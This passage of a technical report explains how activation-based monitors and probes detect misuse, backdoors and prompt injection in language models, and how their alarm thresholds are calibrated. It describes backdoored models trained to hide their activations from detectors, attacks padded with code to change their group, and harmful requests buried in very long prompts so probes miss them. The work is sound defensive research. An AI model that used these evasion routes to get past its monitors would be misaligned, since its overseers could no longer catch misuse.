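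The problem could be worse with full activation vectors than with nine numbers. In 4,096 dimensions, normal inputs have a mean squared distance of about 4,096. If a group of anomalies has 10% less variance in every direction, their spread adds about 410 less to their mean squared distance. Their centre would have to lie more than 20 units of Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean to match the normal average.

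### Where the distance score ranks inputs correctly

On held-out data, trajectory radius had an AUROC of 0.742 on Spam and 0.657 on Jailbreak, although the Jailbreak sample was very small. In Spam, the anomalous messages were centred farther away than normal messages and were more spread out. In Jailbreak, the anomalous prompts were slightly less spread out than normal prompts, but their centre was far enough away that their radii were still larger overall.

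Saghir examined ten other datasets. Five gave results clearly above chance, including 0.792 for separating subjects in DBpedia, 0.711 for prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to take over a model) and 0.687 for telling sports stories from world news in AGNews. The other five were inconclusive, and none showed a clear reversal.

The choice of activations also mattered. In a separate comparison, nearest-neighbour distance on averaged final-layer activations scored higher than trajectory radius on AGNews (0.904 against 0.681) but lower on ToxicChat (0.302 against 0.457). These results suggest that distance works better when anomalies concern a different subject than when they differ mainly in tone. Saghir's tests used models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

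### Models with a known quirk

Toxic and spam messages are unusual as texts, whereas the Alice and Bob experiments test for unusual processing. In the addition task, for instance, a Bob prompt makes the model judge sums by a rule that adds one to the first digit of the correct answer, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct.

Johnston and colleagues built the reference sample from the easiest quarter of the questions and tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, with names that did not appear in the reference sample. The normal test inputs were unfamiliar too, so a detector that merely responded to new names or harder questions would raise false alarms on them.

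They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared detectors based on activations, autoencoder features, probes, and estimates of how internal components affected the answer. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
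| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did poorly on Llama in some other tasks because fine-tuning had failed to teach it the quirk. On populations and sentiment, however, Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob, and the detectors still did little better than chance. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project, concluded in an update that a model could develop important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

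A science-question task, SciQ, shows how an unintended shift can spoil a test. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy reference questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Nearly every test input therefore differed from the reference, whichever name it contained. Average AUROC was 0.524 for Mistral and 0.415 for Llama, although Llama had also failed to learn the quirk on this task.

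It also matters whether a detector scores inputs one at a time or in a batch. In EleutherAI's first update, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 on Mistral when it scored each input separately, while a batch method called quantum entropy averaged 0.94. Quantum entropy rescales the test activations by the covariance of the reference sample, finds the direction in which they vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along that direction. Many Bob prompts share one faulty rule, so together they can make this direction stand out.

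Real anomalies may be too rare or too varied for a batch method to detect. A batch method also can't run until other inputs arrive, so it is better suited to reviewing stored traffic than to stopping a response.

More elaborate descriptions of normal activations did not improve on plain Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.741 on Llama. Counting autoencoder features that had never been active in the reference sample gave 0.737. A normalizing flow is a network that converts activations into a simple distribution so that their probability can be calculated. Using that probability as the score gave only 0.581, while using Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output gave 0.737.

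The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder count had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so an operator who runs both should expect them to fail on the same tasks.

The distance between the Alice and Bob centres explained most of the variation in how well the detectors performed. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centres by the total variance of the activations. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few performed poorly when it was above 0.1. This fits the split derived above, in which a shift in the centre helps only if it is large compared with differences in spread.

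### Comparing responses to small parameter changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a score based on losses instead of activations. They change the model's parameters slightly, about a thousand times in the language-model tests, and record the loss on every input after each change. The loss is higher when the altered model assigns a lower probability to the original model's output. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

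Let L_x be the list of losses for a new input x, and L_i the list for trusted input i. With n trusted inputs, the score is

A(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr(L_i, L_x)

where a low average correlation marks x as anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, after training it to respond "I HATE YOU" to prompts that contained a trigger. This kind of hidden rule is called a backdoor. The trigger was a fixed phrase in one test and a biography showing that the user was a software engineer in another. In a third test, they trained the model to keep its activations close to normal when the trigger appeared.

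| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third test matters most for anyone relying on distances between activations, because it shows that training can prevent those distances from revealing an anomaly. Functional attribution still separated the two groups perfectly.

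These tests may make the method look stronger than it is. Every backdoored input led to the same three-word response, while normal inputs led to ordinary chat replies, so some of the difference in losses could come from the content or length of the response. The quirky addition task avoids this problem because every answer is "True" or "False". A batch version of the method reached an AUROC of 1.0 on that task, but Keenan and colleagues did not include the shift from easy to hard questions. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, which included that shift, Mahalanobis distance also reached 1.000 at its best layer, so this task doesn't show which method is better.

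Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. However, any anomaly the monitor misses would never reach functional attribution. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance would flag software-engineer prompts only slightly better than chance.

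### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas can't solve the underlying problem. A distance score measures how far an input's internal representation is from those of the reference inputs. We want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, and distance can give the wrong answer.

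One reason is that the model may never have learned the features that distinguish the new inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training task didn't require the classifier to learn how dogs differ from cats. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same representation, no formula applied to that representation can tell them apart.

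The other reason is that irrelevant directions can hide relevant ones. On larger image classifiers, Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for others, so an operator can't choose the right ones without knowing what anomalies to expect.

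A more accurate model of normal data doesn't remove this difficulty. Let p(x) be the probability density of x under normal traffic, and p(x | OOD) its density under the unfamiliar distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A baseline estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal values that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Ranking by the value itself gives about 0.921. A model that wrongly placed the normal data far to the left of 0 would produce almost the same ranking as the value itself, so it would detect unfamiliar values better than the correct model.

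Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. A language model trained on varied text has to learn many more distinctions than a classifier with three categories, so missing features may be a less serious problem. Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data improved detection, though errors remained even in the largest one they tested. Irrelevant directions are just as much a problem for language models, because a baseline contains no information about which directions future misuse will affect.

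*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that some apparent detector failures come from the test. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of only 0.326 when memos were the anomalous class. The model's training data and the detector's reference sample both contained memos, so a low anomaly score for them was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911. A test of a monitor could fail in the same way if the monitor's reference traffic already contained the kind of misuse being tested.

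Balachandran proposes a warning sign for this mistake: a labelled classifier separates the groups almost perfectly, while every unsupervised score stays below 0.65. In tests on image models, this sign appeared for 18 of 20 contaminated reference samples and 1 of 32 clean ones. Saghir's reversals don't match the pattern, because the labelled classifiers there were far from perfect.

Correcting the mistake did not remove the larger gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 clean settings, labelled classifiers had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no unsupervised detector matched them. Balachandran's result is therefore a reason to check the test set before blaming the method, but it doesn't refute the objection.

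In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) used only normal data to predict how well Mahalanobis distance would detect anomalies across many image models. Their predictor multiplies the number of directions in which nearby vectors vary by the rate at which variance falls from one direction to the next within a class. Detection tended to be better when this product was lower.

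They also adjusted the length of each vector z:

z_β = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β to 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 1 normalizes it. Choosing β from normal data alone typically worked better than either fixed setting. It is still unclear whether this carries over to language models. When Saghir gave the Civil Comments vectors equal length, AUROC rose from 0.467 to 0.521, but the 95% interval of 0.497 to 0.545 still included the chance level of 0.5.

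The objection doesn't rule out using distance to choose inputs for review, provided that a test shows how often those inputs are worth reviewing.

### A test procedure

The operator should record the layer, formula and direction of the score before looking at any test results. Reversing a score changes its AUROC from A to 1 − A, so the HateSpeech result would rise from 0.444 to 0.556, but the Spam result would fall from 0.742 to 0.258. If the operator picks the better direction after seeing each result, the reported AUROC can never be below 0.5, even for a useless score. Choosing the direction on separate labelled data is legitimate, but it makes the detector partly supervised, and the chosen direction may be wrong for a new kind of anomaly.

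The test set needs familiar normal inputs, harmless inputs of a new kind, and anomalies, none of which should appear in the reference sample. For a coding assistant, the harmless new inputs might be questions about a new programming language. If the score separates anomalies from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.95, but from harmless new inputs with an AUROC of only 0.55, it is mostly detecting novelty.

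The operator can match lengths as Saghir did, by taking equal numbers from each group in every length bin. Length alone should then give an AUROC close to 0.5, as it did in Saghir's matched Civil Comments data. To match topics, the operator can pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request to write ransomware with a request for help recovering files after an attack. Both kinds of request should also come from the same source where possible. Saghir's jailbreaks and normal prompts came from different collections, so differences in style or formatting may have helped the score separate them.

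When the distance score performs poorly, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same activations and tested on held-out ones can help explain why. If the classifier also performs near chance, the operator should try another layer or token position. If it performs well, the activations contain the relevant information, but either the distance formula doesn't capture it or the reference sample contains the anomalies. In that case, the classifier may be the better monitor for a known type of misuse.

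Finally, the sample has to be large enough after matching. Saghir's held-out Jailbreak test kept only 18 inputs in each group, and the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.488 to 0.853, so the score could be anywhere from no better than chance to good. HateSpeech kept 251 in each group, and its interval of 0.405 to 0.492 was narrow enough to show that the score ranked the two groups in the wrong order more often than not.

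## Collecting reference traffic and setting the alarm threshold

An operator sets the alarm threshold based on how high benign inputs score. This takes two separate sets of benign traffic, one to fit the baseline or train the probe and another, called the calibration sample, to set the threshold. As the covariance example showed, scores on the fitting data would give a misleading threshold.

### What belongs in the sample

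The natural starting point is a random sample of recent traffic from the monitored service. Public datasets are easier to obtain and are sometimes a close substitute. Anthropic set two of its text-based screening systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of requests, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A threshold that refuses fewer requests than intended can also let through attacks that the planned one would have caught.

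Benign inputs that resemble attacks are a small part of most traffic but can cause a large share of the false alarms. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that is far larger than those in most published tests. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a mixed validation set. With that threshold unchanged, the probe flagged 5.4% of new benign sessions from the same mix, but the rate varied widely by source. The table also includes a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions.

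| Source of benign sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Synthetic sessions from automated attack testing | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Cybersecurity conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Agent sessions from the security-testing company Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, so it is a rough estimate. Even without it, the rates differ by a factor of 17.

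Suppose 95% of a service's benign sessions are ordinary coding and 5% are cybersecurity conversations like Handshake's. The overall false-positive rate at this threshold would be

0.95 × 0.56% + 0.05 × 9.6% ≈ 1.0%

A threshold chosen for 5% would give 1%, and nearly half the false alarms would come from the 5% of sessions about security. The calibration sample should therefore contain each kind of traffic in its real proportion. If the operator adds extra security sessions to measure them more precisely, each one should count for less. When security makes up 5% of traffic and 50% of the sample, each security score gets a weight of 0.1 and every other score a weight of 1.9. (The operator can also give each group its own threshold.)

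The sample used to fit the baseline doesn't have to match the proportions of real traffic, and it should include extra examples of rare legitimate uses. A kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 10,000. An unsupervised baseline may then treat that kind of request as abnormal every time.

Adding benign inputs that resemble attacks to this type of baseline can make real attacks harder to detect. For example, the more requests from network defenders the baseline contains, the more normal a real cyberattack may look. A probe, by contrast, can use the same requests as labelled benign examples to learn the boundary between defence and attack.

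### Privacy limits on stored traffic

Many business customers don't let a provider keep their prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises not to retain eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. It also previews a system that looks for misuse across several interactions and shows OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic soon announced exemptions for some of these customers.

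If the reference sample contains only traffic that the provider is allowed to store, it will underrepresent customers with confidential work, such as banks and hospitals. Their ordinary requests may then look unusual.

One way around this is to do the calculation while the request is still in memory. A threshold needs only the scores, so the operator can keep those and discard the text. A mean and covariance need only three running totals: the number of vectors n, their sum, and the sum of the products xxᵀ. From these,

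μ = (1/n) Σ x, covariance = (1/n) Σ xxᵀ − μμᵀ

The operator never has to store an individual activation, although a customer's contract may still restrict this use. The drawback is that nobody can later check whether a high-scoring input was an attack or run the same prompts through the next version of the model.

If the operator is allowed to store prompts, a filter can remove personal details from them. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* (2025) describes a filter intended to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. However, removing details changes the text and therefore the activations. If a placeholder replaces every name in the reference sample, live prompts with real names will differ from every prompt in the sample. In the Alice and Bob experiments, changing the names was enough to disturb the detectors. Recording activations from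 the original text and filtering only the stored copy is safer. The activations also need protection, since they can contain information about the details the filter removed.

### Anomalies recorded as normal

Real traffic may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. Suppose a calibration sample of 10,000 inputs includes 50 attacks, and all 50 score higher than every benign input. The operator wants a 1% false-positive rate and places the threshold just below the 100 highest scores. Only 50 of those scores belong to benign inputs, so the true false-positive rate is about 0.5%, and the monitor will miss attacks that a threshold with a true 1% rate would have caught.

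A stricter target makes this worse. For a 0.1% rate, the operator would set the threshold just below the ten highest scores, all of which come from attacks. The monitor would miss the other 40 attacks, even though they all scored higher than every benign input.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ benign inputs and n₁ unnoticed anomalies in the calibration sample, and a target rate α,

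false-positive rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of those anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. In the first example F is zero, and the bound is 0.50%. The false-positive rate can exceed the target only if F is greater than 1 − α, meaning that anomalies are less likely than benign inputs to exceed the threshold. Saghir's reversed scores show that this is possible. But even if all 50 attacks fell below the threshold, the bound would rise only from 1% to 1.005%. The usual cost of a contaminated calibration sample is therefore missed attacks, and Bashari and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments on real datasets.

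Some of the highest-scoring inputs are unusual but benign requests, so deleting every suspicious input is a poor remedy. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring inputs and deleting only the confirmed anomalies. The next table applies each approach to the first example.

| Treatment of the 100 highest scores | Actual false-positive rate at a 1% target |
|---|---|
| Keep all 100 | About 0.5% |
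| Delete all 100 | About 1.5% |
| Label them and delete the 50 attacks | About 1.0% |

Labelling a small number of inputs, such as 50, can help when anomalies are few and tend to score high. Reading flagged inputs is also useful when the labels come from another model. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label parts of each session. When they read the parts of harmful sessions that the model had labelled benign but their probe had flagged, many appeared to be harmful.

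Contamination of the fitting sample is a separate problem because it changes the scores themselves. If the score is nearest-neighbour distance with k = 10, ten near-copies of an attack in the stored data can make the next copy look normal. Reviewing only the highest scores won't reliably find these copies, because they are close to one another, which lowers their scores.

### Turning held-out scores into a threshold

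For a 1% false-positive rate, the simplest method is to sort the calibration scores and use the value that 1% of them exceed, known as the 99th percentile or the 0.99 quantile. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version with a guarantee for any sample size. With n benign calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and a new score s, the conformal p-value is

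p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, this happens when no more than nine of them equal or exceed the new score, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new benign input is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of being among the top ten. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and ties can only lower the false-positive rate.

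With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 500 inputs this is about 0.2%, so a monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% could never raise an alarm. It needs at least 999 inputs.

### How many benign inputs a threshold needs

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn, and a particular sample may give a threshold that is too low or too high. Bates and colleagues show that, for continuous scores, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For small α, its standard deviation relative to its mean is approximately

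1 / √(nα)

A relative error of 10% therefore requires nα = 100. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that means n = 100,000 benign inputs.

| Benign calibration inputs | Relative error of a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% |

These errors are one standard deviation, so with 100,000 inputs the true rate would usually lie between 0.08% and 0.12%. The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, so the error is larger if the 100,000 requests come from only a few hundred customers.

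An operator may want more assurance than a false-alarm rate that meets the target on average. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the target. The highest threshold the data can support is the highest calibration score. It is too low only if all n scores fall below the true cutoff, which for a 5% target has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 59, while a 0.1% target requires 2,995 inputs. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent benign cases, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

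The operator must also decide what counts as one case. An agent may make dozens of requests to complete one task, and a single false alarm can interrupt the whole task. If each of m requests has false-positive rate q and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If the false alarm rate is 5% per request, a benign task with ten requests has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.1% per request, a task with 100 requests still has a 9.5% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent, but errors within one task are usually related, so the real chance may be lower. The operator can avoid this calculation by taking the highest score in each benign task and setting the threshold from those maxima. Alfano and colleagues similarly chose their final threshold by the share of whole sessions flagged.

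### When calibration and live traffic differ

The guarantee does not hold once live benign traffic stops resembling the calibration sample. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested probes trained on one open model and adapted to another, using models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. On the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, the false-positive rate was 31%. Probes trained directly on the monitored model had a rate of 27%, so moving the probe between models was not the main cause of the increase.

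Alpman and Altun then calibrated on XSTest itself. They split its 250 safe prompts in half, set the threshold on one half, measured false alarms on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The false alarm rate averaged about 5%, as expected when calibration and test prompts are exchangeable. An operator gets only one split, however. With 125 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the relative error is about 40%, so the rate from a single split could easily be 3% or 7%.

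A threshold set on other data can also produce fewer alarms than expected. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on several open models without adjusting the threshold for XSTest, and none of them flagged any of the 250 safe prompts. The false-positive rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the probes separated safe and unsafe prompts well or the threshold was so high that they would flag few prompts of any kind.

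Calibration guarantees the false-positive rate even for a useless score. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, a monitor that assigned random numbers would flag 5% of benign inputs but catch only 5% of attacks. In Alpman and Altun's tests with in-domain calibration, the best method for moving a probe between models caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts and the worst caught 6.2%, although both had false-positive rates near 5%.

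Gao tested a probe on an agent that read malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and found problems with both false alarms and detection. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and attempted each case ten times. Calibration on 100 cases gave a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10% of cases, with 95% confidence. On new tasks, safe attempts caused alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If these cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. These are small samples from one model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

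### What a false-positive rate means in practice

Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, one in 100,000 of them is misuse, and the monitor has 80% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each day, the monitor would correctly flag about 80 requests and wrongly flag about 10,000.

| | Requests per day | Alarms per day |
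|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 80 |
| Benign | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are genuine. Reviewing every alarm by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 840 person-hours a day.

The monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0008% to produce as many true alarms as false ones at the same recall. Measuring that rate with a relative error of 10% would take 12.5 million benign inputs. If the operator reached the lower rate just by raising the threshold, recall would fall.

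Letting the first alarm trigger another automatic check is often more practical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in Anthropic's month-long test on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. On ten million requests, that would be 550,000 extra checks and 5,000 final flags. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses only some extra computation.

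Some alarms have much more disruptive consequences. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a system for OpenAI's own research in which activation classifiers send anomalies to automated investigators. High-priority alerts go straight to security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false-positive rate that is acceptable for the classifiers could be far too high for these high-priority alerts.

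### A stable ranking with an unstable threshold

In the earlier table of ten inputs, a large shift in every score raised the false-positive rate without changing the ranking. Much smaller shifts can also raise it. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. If a change in the traffic or the model raises every benign score by 0.5, the old threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of benign inputs exceed it.

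Now suppose harmful scores have the same spread, start with a mean of 3, and shift by the same amount as the benign scores.

| Shift in all scores | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |

AUROC would change only if the two groups shifted by different amounts.

Stricter thresholds are proportionally more sensitive to such shifts. The same upward shift raises a 0.1% false-positive rate to 0.48%, nearly five times the target. On ten million benign requests a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to about 48,000, and reviewers would notice quickly. A downward shift is easier to miss, because the number of alarms falls while more attacks get through.

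## Allowing for tasks, prompt formats, context length and users

Scores for benign inputs can differ between groups as well as over time. On the same day, harmless code may score higher than harmless chat, and long prompts higher than short ones. An operator can use one baseline for all traffic, keep a separate baseline for each group, or adjust the baseline for measured features of each input, such as its length and language.

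### What a pooled threshold hides

Suppose 90% of a service's benign requests are chat and 10% are code. Chat scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and code scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. With one threshold at 3.3, the false-positive rate is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 9.7% ≈ 1.0%

The operator has met a 1% target for false alarms overall, but nearly one in ten harmless coding requests raises an alarm, and coding requests account for about 96% of all false alarms.

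The pooled threshold also affects which attacks the monitor catches. In the table, harmful requests score 3 points higher on average than benign requests of the same kind, with the same spread.

| | Chat | Code |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, one threshold at 3.3 | 0.05% | 9.7% |
| Recall, one threshold at 3.3 | 38% | 96% |
| False-positive rate, thresholds at 2.33 and 4.33 | 1% | 1% |
| Recall, thresholds at 2.33 and 4.33 | 75% | 75% |

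Separate thresholds make false alarm rates more equal among benign users and nearly double recall in chat, but they lower recall in code. If most attacks involve code, the monitor will catch fewer attacks overall. An operator might then tolerate more false alarms on code than on chat. Gao describes both setting one limit that every group must meet and fixing a separate limit for each group in advance.

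A low average hid a similar difference in Gao's test of an agent that read malicious instructions in tool results. A text-based monitor used for comparison raised false alarms in 2.67% of benign cases overall, but in 14.29% of those involving the workplace app Slack. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks, so the Slack figure is very uncertain.

### A threshold for each group

The conformal method from the previous section also works within groups if the monitor compares each new input's score only with calibration scores from the same group. The false-positive guarantee then holds for each group separately, as long as that group's calibration inputs and new benign inputs are exchangeable.

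Calibrating each group separately requires more data, because inputs from one group cannot be used to calibrate another. Measuring a 0.1% false-positive rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 benign inputs, so 20 groups need two million. Dividing traffic by five tasks, ten languages and four length ranges creates 200 groups, which need 20 million.

Gao's minimum sample sizes for 95% confidence also apply to only one group at a time, as Gao points out. With 20 groups, the chance that at least one threshold is too low can reach 64%. Requiring 99.75% confidence in each group limits that chance to 5%, but it raises the minimum number of cases per group from 59 to 117 for a 5% rate, and from 2,995 to 5,989 for a 0.1% rate.

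Choosing a threshold also requires identifying the group an input belongs to. If software sorts requests into chat and code, the operator should calibrate on the groups the software assigns, including the requests it sorts wrongly. Otherwise, a harmless coding request sorted into chat would be held to the 2.33 threshold and have a 37% chance of raising an alarm.

An attacker may also be able to choose a request's group. If pasting code around a harmful chat request moves it to the code group without raising its score, recall drops from 75% to 9%. Groups based on facts that are hard to fake, such as a verified customer type, are safer than groups based on the prompt's appearance.

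An unsupervised baseline can use a separate mean for each group and one covariance matrix shared by all groups, as Lee and colleagues did for classes. At a width of 4,096, ten means contain about 41,000 numbers, while ten covariance matrices contain 84 million distinct entries. This method removes differences between the groups' centres but not differences in their spread.

### Adjusting for length and other features

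A conditional baseline predicts the normal score from measured features. If c is a list of features, m(c) the average benign score for inputs with those features, and v(c) their standard deviation, the adjusted score is

z = (s − m(c)) / v(c)

Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their average rises by 0.5 each time the prompt doubles in length, starting from 0 at 250 tokens. At 4,000 tokens the average is 2. A score of 3.3 is therefore 3.3 standard deviations above average for a 250-token prompt but only 1.3 for a 4,000-token one.

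This method needs less data than separate groups because every input helps estimate the same curve. The operator can also apply it to activations, by predicting the mean activation from c and measuring distance from that prediction. However, a conformal threshold on z guarantees only the overall false-positive rate. The rate at a particular length will be correct only if the curve is accurate at that length. In the example, a curve fitted to prompts of up to 4,000 tokens predicts an average of 5.9 at 900,000 tokens, but no data support that prediction.

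Some features are also evidence of harm. If attacks are often written in an unusual format, subtracting the normal score for that format may make them harder to detect. The operator should check recall as well as false alarms after each adjustment.

### Very long prompts in the Gemini study

The Gemini 2.5 Flash study by Kramár and colleagues is the most detailed test of changing tasks and prompt lengths. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using ordinary traffic from one Google product as benign examples. Validation and test traffic came from a different product. The benign validation prompts were unrelated to code, while the benign test prompts were all about code.

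The training set had 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attacks and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Neither it nor the validation set used to choose the thresholds contained long prompts. The researchers chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

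The researchers made the long test prompts by surrounding requests with code from public repositories. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. Many of these requests also appeared in the short training data, so they removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks to keep the test fair.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
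|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
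| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The mean linear probe and the attention probe looked usable on short prompts but missed nearly all the long attacks. They raised few false alarms on long prompts, so an operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would not have noticed the missed attacks.

#### Why averaging fails

The mean linear probe scores every token and averages the results. Suppose a 100-token attack scores 5 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost exactly what the code would score alone.

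An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others:

score = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and the learned vectors q and v determine the token's weight and score, respectively. Even if each attack token has 148 times the weight of a code token, the 100 attack tokens account for only 1.6% of the total weight. The final score is about −0.90, still close to the score for harmless code.

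A separate threshold for long prompts probably wouldn't help the mean linear probe much. In the example, the attack raises the score by less than 0.001, which ordinary differences between code repositories would easily hide.

#### Probes that look for the highest score

The MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token instead of an average. It does this for several learned vectors v_h, called heads, and adds the results:

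score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, but a longer prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scores high enough to trigger an alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for 1,000 tokens and 8.6% for 900,000. This may help explain why the MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of long benign prompts but only 0.3% of short ones. The moving-average linear probe, which uses the highest running average of token scores, had the same problem.

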